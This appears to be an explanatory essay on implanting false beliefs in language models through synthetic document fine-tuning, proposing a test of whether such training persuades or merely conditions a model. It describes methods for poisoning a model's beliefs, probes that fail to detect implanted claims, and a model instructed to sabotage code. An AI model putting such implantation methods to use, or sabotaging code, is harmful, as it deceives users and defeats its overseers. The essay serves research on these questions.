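# Sensitivity to argument quality as a test of whether fine-tuning persuades a model

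## What happens when a model is fine-tuned to believe something?

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a chosen set of texts, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Most fine-tuning teaches a format or a skill, but some makes a model assert and act on a claim it used to reject. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted the claims that Roman concrete mends itself by absorbing methane from the air and that Kansas voters approved a 2022 abortion amendment they had actually rejected. Models trained this way mostly kept defending such claims when a second model argued against them.

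It is an open question whether fine-tuning ever persuades a model. One proposal, the argument-quality test, would count a change from fine-tuning as persuasion only if the change would have been weaker had the training texts offered worse arguments or less plausible claims. Such a test is needed because of the way training works.

### Next-token training

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To train it, a developer feeds it a document of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, and computes the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model predicted that document:

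L(w) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁ ; w)

Here w stands for the weights, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the document contains the words "gravity weakens with the cube of the distance". A model that has learned ordinary physics might give "cube" a probability of 0.001 (an illustrative figure). The word then adds −ln(0.001) ≈ 6.9 to the sum. If the model had given it a probability of 0.9, the word would have added about 0.1.

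The next step is to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for each batch of documents. The weight update, Δw, is the final weights minus the starting weights, and it is the only change fine-tuning makes to the model.

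L(w) depends only on the document's tokens and the model's probabilities for them, not on whether the document is true. If the sentence had read "with the square of the distance", the same calculation would have made "square" more likely. The model first learned the inverse square law this way during pretraining, the long first training run on web pages and books, which uses the same loss. It learned the right exponent because physics textbooks mostly print it, and it learned other true things because the people who wrote the training text tended to write them.

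### Implanting an inverse cube law

If a model can learn true beliefs from what people write, a researcher who controls the texts should be able to give it false ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is a method for doing this. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) have a language model write many documents that treat a claim as true, then fine-tune a model on those documents as if they were more pretraining data. They intended the method for safety uses, where a false belief could overwrite dangerous knowledge or help catch a misbehaving model. In one demonstration, they implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code marked with an "ignore" comment. A model told to sabotage code then sometimes added such comments, which would help an inspector find the sabotage.

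One claim that Slocum and colleagues used is that Isaac Newton discovered an inverse cube law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r³, and published it in the *Principia* in 1687. This claim alone leaves many questions open, such as whether a year on Earth is still the same length and, if so, why. The researchers therefore begin with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim holds, including background, supporting reasoning and consequences.

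They draw a handful of key facts from the universe context. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it (academic papers, news articles, textbooks), develops more specific ideas for each kind, and writes several documents for each idea. It then critiques and revises every document. Wang and colleagues originally reported that this revision step made a large difference. In a correction added in June 2025, they reported that a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision still helped, but less.

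Documents made in this way give many reasons to believe the claims they implant. For example, another implanted claim is that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. Its universe context cites a researcher's 2018 discovery, an analysis of 14 million trades, brain scans that explain the mechanism, and a hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23 per cent. All of this evidence is invented, but it would give a reader who took it at face value a fairly good argument for the claim.

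The training set also contains ordinary web text. A model trained only on gravity documents learns the law, but it also learns to bring up the subject when it isn't relevant. For example, after Slocum and colleagues implanted a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, the model mentioned the drug in an answer about careers in healthcare policy. To reduce this problem, they mixed in one web document for every synthetic one and began each synthetic document with a short tag, which they excluded from the loss. The model then associates the documents' contents with the tag and is less inclined to bring them up without it.

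In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents for each claim, together with 40,000 web documents. The synthetic documents were about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, and cost roughly $80 to generate. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used the same number of synthetic documents, of the same length, for its own set of false facts. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They used LoRA, a common way to save resources in fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to them. At eight documents per step, one pass through 40,000 documents takes 5,000 steps. Signs of belief typically appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000 synthetic documents. If the model answers physics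 questions differently after training, without being shown any document about cubic gravity, Δw is the reason.

### Measuring an implanted belief

Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a fact if it behaves consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts. This definition does not imply that the model has experiences. They add that it remains uncertain whether language models have beliefs in a meaningful sense.

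Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, use it in the same way, but note that behaviour alone cannot prove a model has a belief, because developers can train a model to profess one. Their own experiment has this problem. They tried to build a single model that would believe any fact placed in a special field of its prompt, and in a later stage of training they rewarded it for acting on the fact without citing the prompt as the source. Its belief scores rose, but they warn that the scores are harder to trust because the training targeted what the scores measure.

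A model's answer to a single question is therefore weak evidence that it believes something. Slocum and colleagues look at three properties, which they collectively call belief depth.

Generality is the extent to which the model uses the implanted claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly. Suppose the claim is that cakes bake at 450°F (the true figure is nearer 350°F). The researchers might ask the model for smart oven code, advice on temperature safety in commercial bakeries, or a rough estimate (a Fermi estimate) of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The maintenance estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. A second model then judges whether each answer fits the false claim or the true one, and the researchers set aside the ambiguous answers. Some implanted beliefs affect answers on distant topics, as when false beliefs about gravity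 affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

Robustness is the degree to which a model holds to the implanted claim under pressure. The researchers start with an open question, such as "What is the equation for gravitational attraction?", and then move to harder tests. They tell the model that someone has just fine-tuned it on a falsehood and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They ask it to find the errors in a passage that agrees with the implanted claim. They also have a second model argue against the claim over four turns of debate, pointing out contradictions.

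SDF differs in this respect from simply telling a model what to say. Models that had only received the false claim in their prompt did well on the tests of generality but often abandoned the claim when challenged. Models instructed to pretend that the claim was true gave the expected false answers to direct questions but did poorly when told to scrutinise their own reasoning. SDF therefore seems to do more than teach a model to pretend.

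The tests can also disagree about a single model, as in the standard example of cubic gravity. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, on documents asserting that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but when it was shown descriptions of both laws side by side and asked which was more likely to be true, it picked the inverse square law. There is no good yes-or-no answer to whether this model believed the claim, which is one reason to speak of how deeply a claim is implanted. Claims that contradict basic science are generally the hardest to implant deeply.

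The third property concerns internal representations. As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell true statements from false ones by their activations, using 200 statements about topics such as companies and plants. They then applied the probe to the implanted claim and to the true claim it contradicts. They counted the implant as a success if the probe classified the false claim as true and the true one as false.

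The researchers also ran a stricter version on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing, trained a probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out. When this probe misses a false claim, the method has found no linear feature that separates the claim from knowledge. But a probe that does pick out an implanted claim may not have detected disbelief. The synthetic documents contain far more words for surprise than ordinary web text does, and the researchers suspect that the probe partly relies on this difference.

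### Reasons and conditioning

One man may fear dogs because he has read alarming statistics about bites, and another because a dog once bit him. If the first man learns that the statistics were wrong, his fear should fade, but the second may accept every argument that dogs are safe and still cross the street to avoid one. We would naturally say that the first man was moved by reasons and the second by conditioning. People generally care a great deal about which of these a teacher or an advertiser is using on them.

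Training a language model does not seem to allow for this contrast. If the training set contains a careful argument for the inverse cube law, gradient descent makes the premises, the word "therefore" and the conclusion more probable, all by the same rule. It applies that rule to a silly argument too. Slocum and colleagues even opened each synthetic document with a notice that it was there to make a model believe something false. For all but the most outlandish claims, the notice had little or no effect on the implanted belief, although the model easily recognised, when asked, that the documents were false. It seems very likely that the training would have its effect whatever the documents said in support of their claims.

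Fine-tuning may still do more than condition a model, even though reasons don't appear in the loss formula. A neuroscientist could describe what happens in a reader's brain when an argument convinces her by talking about synapses changing strength, without mentioning reasons, and the argument would still have played a part. The model computes its probability for each token from all the text before it, and that computation could respond differently to good and bad arguments without contradicting the formula. We need experiments to find out whether it does, and whether the difference affects Δw.

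The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to correct an AI system's bad values by arguing with it or by retraining it. Argument offers some protection against developers' mistakes, because mistaken developers should tend to have worse arguments, and a system that responds to reasons should be harder to mislead. Retraining lacks this safeguard, since it would instill a mistake as readily as a correction. But good arguments may fail to move a system with bad values, or the system may argue better than the people overseeing it. In those cases, retraining has the advantage of working whether or not the system is persuaded.

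Fine-tuning a model to believe falsehoods also raises the question of how we ought to treat it. Wang and colleagues note that current models, when asked, often express discomfort at the idea of being taught falsehoods. The researchers leave open whether models have preferences that deserve moral consideration, but they worry that models that come to expect this treatment may stop trusting what humans tell them.

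Fine-tuning a model on documents full of arguments is hard to classify as either arguing with it or retraining it. Suppose a developer has ten thousand essays written on why honesty matters, fine-tunes a model on them, and reports that the model has been persuaded. A critic replies that the developer retrained the model and merely used the essays as material. The two can agree about every document in the training set, the loss, and every number in the weight update. Any remaining disagreement is about what would have happened if the arguments in the essays had been bad.

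## What exactly does the argument-quality test say?

The developer and the critic could settle their dispute by training a second copy of the model on essays that are as long, fluent and insistent as the originals but badly argued. If the second copy changed as much as the first, the quality of the arguments would have made no difference, and the critic would seem to be right. The argument-quality test builds on this comparison by making sensitivity to argument quality a condition for persuasion.

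Let p be the claim that the documents support, and let B(w) be some measure of how far a model with weights w believes p, such as the share of a fixed list of questions that it answers in line with p. The model starts with weights w₀. Training it on a corpus D (a collection of documents) gives it weights w_D, and the change in belief is

E(D) = B(w_D) − B(w₀)

Let D* be a second corpus that matches D in length, style and the number of times it mentions p, but gives worse support for p. Then the update from D is persuasion only if

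E(D) > E(D*)

Suppose a model answers in line with the inverse cube law on 2 per cent of physics questions before training and on 82 per cent after training on well-argued documents, so that E(D) is 80 points. If badly argued documents also raise the figure to 82 per cent, the update fails the test. If they raise it to 52 per cent, the update passes, although the bad arguments also produce 50 of the 80 points. The gap, E(D) − E(D*), is therefore worth reporting along with the verdict, because gaps of 30 points and 2 points both pass but are very different results.

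The matching matters because training makes a model more likely to produce whatever its documents contain. If D asserted the inverse cube law twice as often as D*, it would probably implant the law faster even if every argument in it were nonsense. Length can also mislead the people who grade the arguments. In *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) note that length has questionable power to predict how good people think an argument is, and that some researchers control for it when they build datasets.

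The words "only if" make this a necessary condition for persuasion but not a sufficient one. An update that fails the test wasn't persuasion, but an update can pass without being persuasion if the better arguments had their extra effect through something other than their merit.

E is also subject to every difficulty of measuring belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether SDF has implanted a belief requires essentially the same methods as checking whether an ordinary model has one, and that the same doubts about role-play apply. If B mostly measures role-play, a pass would only show that good arguments make the role-play more committed.

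### Why different reasons should make a difference

A juror might decide to convict before the trial opens, hear the prosecutor make an excellent case, vote guilty, and repeat the prosecutor's points when a friend asks him why. We wouldn't say that the prosecutor persuaded him, because he would have voted the same way after a terrible speech. It seems that reasons persuade someone only if different reasons would have affected him differently.

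The juror's ability to repeat the case is no evidence that it persuaded him, and the same is true of a fine-tuned model. When Slocum and colleagues had a second model argue against an implanted claim, the fine-tuned models often tried to persuade their opponent by citing supporting details from the universe context. Training had made the evidence and the claim more probable together, so the models could cite the evidence whether or not it had helped to implant the claim, although the same behaviour in a person would suggest that the evidence had convinced them. We would learn more by making the evidence worse and training again.

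The test also fits the practical reason to care about persuasion, because the gap between E(D) and E(D*) measures how much relying on argument protects against a developer whose arguments are bad.

The test might seem too strict, since people persuade one another by many means besides good arguments. *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) studied 3,051 debates from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. Conceding a point and showing empathy both predicted success. Using logic and evidence, as labelled by a language model, weakly predicted failure. The researchers warn that this label may show only that a reply mentioned evidence, not that it used evidence well, so the result does not mean that people ignore good arguments.

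They also distinguish dialectical persuasion, in which reasoned argument and shared evidence bring people towards the truth, from rhetorical persuasion, which covers whatever influences an audience. The argument-quality test checks for the dialectical kind. An update could fail it and still count as persuasion in the looser sense in which a charming salesman persuades a customer.

### Argument quality, plausibility and credibility

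The short form of the test groups worse arguments with less plausible claims, but argument quality, plausibility and source credibility can all vary separately. Psychologists have long sorted the influences on persuasion by who says what to whom, a formula that Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) trace to a 1948 work by Harold Lasswell. For a training document, the "who" is the apparent author and the "what" includes the arguments. The "whom" is the model, and how plausible a claim seems depends on what the model has already learned.

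A document could support the false claim that cakes bake best at 450°F. In it, a food scientist at a state university reports baking 300 identical sponge cakes at temperatures between 300°F and 500°F and finding that blind tasters clearly preferred the ones baked at 450°F.

A version that lowers only the argument quality keeps the scientist, the university and the claim, but she reports that her grandmother always baked at 450°F and once won a ribbon at the county fair. A version that lowers only the source credibility keeps the 300 cakes but attributes the report to an anonymous commenter on a recipe forum. A version that lowers only the prior plausibility keeps the scientist and the experiment but widens the range of temperatures, and the tasters prefer cakes baked at 900°F.

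Of these three documents, only the one about the grandmother belongs in D*. The 900°F document changes p, so a researcher who used it would be comparing beliefs in two different claims, which may start at very different levels. Slocum and colleagues vary plausibility this way, by changing the claim. Their most plausible group of claims was about events after the model's training data ended. One was that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. The model often favoured these claims before any fine-tuning. If belief in a claim starts at 70 per cent, it can rise by only 30 points, so a small rise would not show that the documents were unpersuasive.

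Resistance to implausible claims is also different from sensitivity to argument quality. A model that resists the 900°F claim is relying on what it had already learned about ovens. It could do that and still learn as much from the weak argument about the grandmother's ribbon as from the strong one about the 300 cakes.

Source credibility also complicates the test because a sensible reader should take it into account. In the model of belief that Freeborn and colleagues use, evidence affects belief in a claim through a background assumption, such as that the source is reliable. Suppose a reader thinks the cake claim is 90 per cent likely if the source is reliable and 30 per cent likely if it isn't. If her confidence in the source rises from 50 to 80 per cent, her confidence in the claim should rise by (0.9 − 0.3) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.18, from 60 to 78 per cent. A language model could rationally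 give weight to credentials in the same way. But that would be a response to the author rather than to the argument, so D and D* should have equally credible sources.

"Argument quality" also needs a definition. Wachsmuth and colleagues describe a taxonomy of 15 notions of it, ranging from logical cogency to rhetorical effectiveness, and stress that judgements of quality are subjective. The test cannot use effectiveness, because if a good argument is by definition one that moves its audience, a researcher could fill D* with whatever moved the model least, and every update would pass. Someone has to judge how well the reasons support the conclusion without considering their effect on the model. Invented evidence can still make a good argument in this sense, as it did for the Fibonacci claim.

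### Slower, lower or less robust

An implanted belief can be weaker in more than one way. Bad arguments might make it form more slowly, so that the model needs more documents to reach a given level of belief. They might leave that level lower at the end of training. Or they might leave it just as high but make the belief less robust, so that the model abandons it sooner when someone challenges it.

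When and how belief is measured can decide whether an update passes the test. Suppose that a model reaches 50 per cent belief after 3,000 well-argued documents or 9,000 badly argued ones, and 95 per cent after 40,000 of either. A researcher who measures belief only at the end will find no difference between the two corpora, but if she stops both runs at 5,000 documents, she will find a large one. If she has each finished model debate a sceptic, she may find that belief holds at 90 per cent in one and falls to 40 in the other. The formula covers all of these cases, since B can be a measurement at any point in training, with or without a challenge, but anyone who reports that an update passed should specify which measurement they used.

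Results on robustness can differ from results on a model's first answers. Sutradhar and Roger found that their models with the special prompt field did better than a model that received the fact in an ordinary prompt. But the beliefs of their models did not withstand push-back over several turns, and they held up less well than beliefs implanted by ordinary SDF. This was not an instance of the argument-quality test, because the two methods differed in much more than argument quality (ordinary SDF used 10,000 documents for its one fact, and the other method used 200 to 500 for each fact). Still, the result suggests that a researcher who never challenged her models could miss a real difference between them.

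### Strong and weak arguments for an exam

Psychologists compared the effects of good and bad arguments on people long before language models were fine-tuned. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) studied 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. As a cover story, they told the students that the chancellor was seeking recommendations on policy and asked them to rate a recorded statement for its broadcast quality. Every recording argued that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating, and the researchers wanted to know whether the students came to agree.

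Some students heard strong arguments, such as that such exams had reversed a decline in standardised test scores at other universities. Others heard weak ones, such as that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The same man read both versions, which were the same length and had eight arguments each. The researchers attributed the message either to a Carnegie commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. They also told half the students that the change might come next year, when it would affect them, and the other half that it might come in ten years, when it would not.

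The table gives each group's average attitude to the exam in standardised units. Higher numbers mean more favourable attitudes. The last row is for 18 students who heard no recording.

| Arguments and source | Change next year | Change in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, Carnegie commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, Carnegie commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
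| Weak, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |
| No recording (both dates together) | −0.18 | −0.18 |

Subtracting the no-recording figure gives a human version of E. When the exam might come next year and the Carnegie commission was the source, the strong arguments moved opinion by 0.82 and the weak ones by −0.20, which clearly passes the test. When the exam was ten years off, the same recordings moved opinion by 0.58 and 0.43, and the difference was not statistically significant. The distant exam made the source matter more and the arguments less. So sensitivity to argument quality depends on the audience's motive to think as well as on the message.

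In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern with magazine advertisements that featured either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. However, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* describes "somewhat unstable results" from studies of whether a personal stake leads people to weigh messages without bias.

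The argument-quality test takes its matched design from experiments like these. Chaiken (1980) earlier compared a message containing six arguments with one containing two, and found that the six-argument message changed the minds of highly involved listeners more. But a listener can notice that a speaker has a lot of arguments without thinking about any of them. Petty and colleagues ruled out this explanation by using eight arguments in every recording, and matching the number of mentions of p serves a similar purpose.

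They also found that argument quality affected how qualified the author seemed. Students who heard the strong arguments rated the author's qualifications at 7.6 on an 11-point scale, against 4.9 for those who heard the weak ones. Changing the stated source from the high-school class to the Carnegie commission raised the rating less, from 5.7 to 6.8. This should concern anyone who plans to vary one feature at a time, because improving a document's arguments may also raise its credibility, even if the byline stays the same.

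The analogy with fine-tuning is weak partly because of how the arguments were chosen. Petty and colleagues used a pretest, selecting strong arguments that had drawn mostly favourable thoughts and weak ones that had drawn mostly counterarguments. This was reasonable for studying when people attend to arguments, but it would be close to circular in a test of whether a model responds to the merits of arguments at all.

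The other problem is that the students could decide how much to think about what they heard. They remembered somewhat more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones (4.2 against 3.2), but among students who had heard the same kind of argument, those who remembered more were hardly any more likely to agree. Evaluating the arguments seems to have mattered more than memorising them. Fine-tuning trains a model to predict the words of thousands of documents, which is much more like memorising, and we can't learn from experiments on students whether the model also evaluates the arguments.

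### Reasons-responsiveness

Philosophers have used a similar idea to explain when people are responsible for what they do. Fischer and Ravizza (1998) argue that a person has the kind of control that responsibility requires if her action comes from a mechanism that is her own and that responds to reasons in the right way. A mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. To find out whether it responds to reasons, we hold it fixed and consider what it would have produced had the reasons been different.

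They reject two simple versions of this requirement. Strong reasons-responsiveness requires that the agent would recognise and act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise whenever there was one. This is too strict, because a weak-willed shoplifter who knows he shouldn't steal is still responsible for stealing. Weak reasons-responsiveness requires this in only one possible case, which is too lenient. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a shoplifter who would hold back only if a teenager in the café next door happened to be reading the novel *Ham on Rye*. He responds to something he treats as a reason, but in such a strange pattern that we hesitate to blame him.

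Fischer and Ravizza settle on a moderate version. The agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that an outsider could understand, which includes seeing why some reasons are stronger than others. But the agent needs only some capacity to act on those reasons.

With a single D*, the argument-quality test resembles the weak version. A model could pass because its update happened to be smaller for that one set of bad arguments, even if the update was the same size for all the others. Such a pass would show as little as the shoplifter's respect for *Ham on Rye*. A better test would use several corpora, with arguments ranging from excellent to hopeless, and look for an effect that shrinks in a sensible order. Requiring it to shrink at every slight decline in quality would repeat the mistake of the strong version, and human readers would surely fail.

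The distinction between recognising a reason and reacting to it also applies to models. Slocum and colleagues' models could recognise documents as false and still take in their claims. Similarly, a model might judge arguments very well in conversation and still fail the argument-quality test, because E measures only how the fine-tuning update varies with argument quality.

Fischer and Ravizza's other requirement, that the mechanism be the agent's own, is harder to apply to fine-tuning. A reader who changes her mind after weighing an argument has done the weighing herself. In fine-tuning, a program that the developer chose adjusts the model's weights, using probabilities that the model produces. It isn't obvious that this process belongs to the model in the way that deliberation belongs to a person, and sensitivity to argument quality would not make it the model's own.

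### Nozick's sensitivity condition

The counterfactual form of the test resembles the sensitivity condition in the theory of knowledge. Nozick (1981) observed that the intermediate links between a fact and our belief in it can produce the belief even when the fact is missing. Someone who happens to look at a stopped clock at the right moment forms a true belief about the time, but she doesn't know what time it is. *where sensitivity don't work* (Dacela, 2017) quotes Nozick's analysis, on which a person knows that p only if p is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. Most philosophers now use "the sensitivity condition" to mean the requirement that she would not believe p if it were false. Becker and Black connect this condition with a capacity to discriminate, and they note that Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman had proposed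 versions of it in the 1970s.

Nozick saw that this was too simple. Suppose a grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits her. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was well to spare her worry, and she would believe them. So she would believe he was well even if he weren't, yet she clearly knows he is well when she can see him. Nozick therefore held the method fixed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, his revised condition is that someone knows p by a method only if she would not believe p by that method if p were false. The grandmother meets this condition because her method was looking, and if her grandson were ill, looking would not have led her to believe he was well.

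The argument-quality test needs the same repair. Suppose a developer was so determined to implant a claim that, if his arguments had been worse, he would have kept adding documents until the model believed it. The model would then have ended up with the belief however bad the arguments were, but only because the developer persisted. This doesn't show that the arguments he actually used had no influence. So both runs must have the same starting weights, settings and amount of text.

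Nozick's theory is notoriously unclear about what counts as the same method, and the argument-quality test has some of the same difficulty. If the method includes the exact words of the corpus, training on any other corpus is a different method, and the comparison becomes impossible. It is sensible to treat the training procedure as the method and the documents as what varies.

Nozick's condition also concerns what a person would believe if p were false, whereas a researcher running the argument-quality test keeps the truth of p fixed and changes the argument for it. An implanted falsehood automatically fails Nozick's condition, because p is false and the model believes it anyway. It might still pass the argument-quality test, just as a good argument from false evidence can persuade a careful person of something untrue.

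## Do implausible claims implant less robustly, and what does that show?

Researchers have found that the most outlandish claims are the hardest to implant firmly through fine-tuning. Likewise, it takes more to convince a careful person that gravity follows an inverse cube law than that a golfer turned down an offer. But a training process that ignored reasons altogether could produce the same pattern, so the finding doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning persuades, even though the short form of the argument-quality test mentions less plausible claims alongside worse arguments.

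### Four classes of claim

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, normally one per model, and sorted them into four classes. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

| Class | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
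| Before cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The heuristics used to sort the claims roughly track how hard a claim is to implant. So the finding that egregious claims are hard to implant may partly result from the sorting.

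High scores for the after-cutoff claims are also weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning, since the original model often favoured those claims already. The researchers had picked surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and implanted accounts in which those events hadn't happened. Models often declined to discuss such recent events (about 50 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 20 per cent after), and the scores exclude those refusals.

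Wang and colleagues had earlier used three classes, with no separate class for subtle claims. Their egregious class included the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are, and the claim that astronomers discovered a dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024. The second claim is false, but it doesn't contradict any basic science, and a model could easily find it believable. A researcher's label is only a rough guide to what a model finds implausible, so it is better to measure the model's own prior where possible.

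### Where egregious claims fail

Most implanted claims affected what the models did as well as what they said. On practical tasks, the fine-tuned models acted on their implanted claims at a high rate in every class except the egregious one. For example, when Slocum and colleagues asked the model with the Fibonacci claim to repair a failing trading algorithm, it wrote the ratios 0.236, 0.382 and 0.618 into the code and credited the invented researcher.

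Challenging the beliefs gave a similar result. Telling a model that it had just been fine-tuned on a falsehood lowered its belief only slightly, although belief in some egregious claims fell further. Most beliefs also survived four turns of debate. When a second model pointed out that a claim conflicted with other facts, the fine-tuned model often replied vaguely that a nuanced understanding was needed, which let it keep both the claim and the facts.

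Asking for a critique separated the classes more clearly. In one example, the researchers took an account of the vote written by the model with the Kansas claim, showed it to the same model, said it came from a model with false beliefs, and asked what was wrong. The model raised a muddled point about whether the courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. Models with egregious claims were much better at finding the error. The result for cubic gravity was again mixed. The model used the false law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

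Egregious claims did worst in the side-by-side comparison of the true and false worlds, where belief in them was low. Wang and colleagues had found the same. Their fine-tuned models answered ordinary questions in line with the implanted claims in all three plausibility classes, but belief in the side-by-side comparison fell steadily from the most plausible class to the least.

The claim that reviewers skip code marked "ignore" scored close to zero on the comparison, although it had changed how a model sabotaged code. It therefore seems more accurate to say that implausible claims implant "less robustly" than that they implant "less". An egregious claim can influence what a model does even if the claim fails almost completely when the model considers whether it is true.

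Repeating an egregious claim can even weaken a model's belief in it. Slocum and colleagues gave models they had already fine-tuned a system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation) asserting the same claim again. This slightly strengthened belief in the subtle and before-cutoff claims but significantly weakened it for egregious ones, perhaps because the prompt drew attention to how implausible they were.

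Giving Qwen3-32B more time to reason did not consistently weaken its belief in false claims, even egregious ones. The researchers tested the model, which is trained to reason at length before answering, on two egregious claims, two subtle ones and two about events before its cutoff. They varied its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens, after which it mostly repeated itself, and found no consistent effect for any of the three classes. The model switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on the more plausible ones.

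Sutradhar and Roger tested their models with the special prompt field on the same four classes of claim. One of their egregious claims was that light travels more slowly than sound. To test robustness, they had a user ask whether the model was sure of its answer, then say that authoritative sources disagreed. Egregious claims held up poorly, which fits the other results.

But claims about events after the cutoff also implanted weakly. The researchers suggest that, because the model knew nothing about these events, it attributed the claims to the prompt instead of treating them as its own knowledge. Ordinary SDF has no such prompt to which the model could attribute the claims. Not all the after-cutoff claims were plausible, either. In one, the physics laboratory CERN announced in March 2026 that it had discovered a "chrono force" that acts only on particles moving faster than 0.9 times the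 speed of light. A model can find this unlikely without knowing any news from that month.

It isn't clear whether egregious claims will become harder to implant as models improve. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three Claude models of increasing capability, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on egregious claims and found that belief stayed roughly constant. Slocum and colleagues tried six claims, two of them egregious, on open-weight models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and belief stayed level or rose with size. They also got strong results from GPT-4.1, though they had to train it on invented conversations rather than plain documents. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models may have stronger priors and detect conflicts more easily, but their largest model had 27 billion weights, and none of the models in these three studies is among the strongest of 2026.

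### What probes find

If a model says a claim is true but represents it internally as false, its answers may not reflect what it believes. Slocum and colleagues found that their standard probe, trained on ordinary facts, usually classified an implanted claim as true and the truth it replaced as false. The main exceptions were the most egregious claims.

The stricter probe, which the researchers trained partly on implanted claims, caught many more implanted falsehoods. It identified most of them, but missed all of the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff claims. Even when the researchers made detection easier by leaving implanted true claims out of the probe's training, which let it use any trace of synthetic text, it still classified all of the after-cutoff claims and some of the before-cutoff claims as ordinary knowledge.

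So plausible claims are harder to distinguish from knowledge, both in the model's internals and in its answers. But the difference a probe detects may not be disbelief. The researchers found that one such probe relied partly on features that respond to falsehoods, partly on features for "what if" scenarios that defy physics, and partly on features for how normal or conventional something is.

Sutradhar and Roger measured something closer to explicit doubt. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates the activations in a model's middle layers into words, to count how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared while a model was answering. In a model trained with ordinary SDF, the count was high for false claims in general but low for the claim it had been trained to believe. They did not report the count by class, so it doesn't show whether egregious claims leave more doubt. It does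 suggest that a probe can distinguish an implanted claim from a true one even when the lens shows little sign of explicit doubt.

### More documents, and more varied ones

Egregious claims also take more training to implant. Slocum and colleagues found that 10,000 synthetic documents were enough to produce high levels of belief in subtle and before-cutoff claims, as measured by direct questions. Belief in egregious claims kept growing as they increased the number of documents to 40,000.

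They then kept the amount of training fixed and varied the number of unique documents. Training on 2,000 documents about 20 times each takes as many steps as training on 40,000 documents once. For the more plausible claims, they could cut the number of unique documents substantially without weakening belief. For egregious claims, repeating documents worked less well than using more unique ones. Belief in the "ignore" comment claim, measured by open-ended questions, fell from 80 per cent with 40,000 unique documents to 50 per cent with 2,000.

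This resembles a response to evidence, since someone who doubts a strange story should take more notice of twenty newspapers reporting it than of one article read twenty times. But memorisation could also explain it. After a few passes, the model may have begun to memorise the 2,000 documents, and the better it predicts their words, the smaller the gradient they produce. Fresh documents keep the gradient large. If so, variety would help however bad the documents' arguments were.

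### Predicting which claims will take

Slocum and colleagues measured how plausible the model found each of the 24 claims before fine-tuning, to avoid relying on their own labels. They asked it to rate each claim on a scale where 1 meant inconceivable, 5 meant false but conceivable, and 10 meant true. They also gave it multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, and recorded the log-probability it assigned to the false option. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to see how well each measure predicted belief after fine-tuning.

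A claim's starting log-probability predicted well how robustly it implanted, accounting for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of the belief tests (r² near 0.6). The model's stated ratings predicted it less well.

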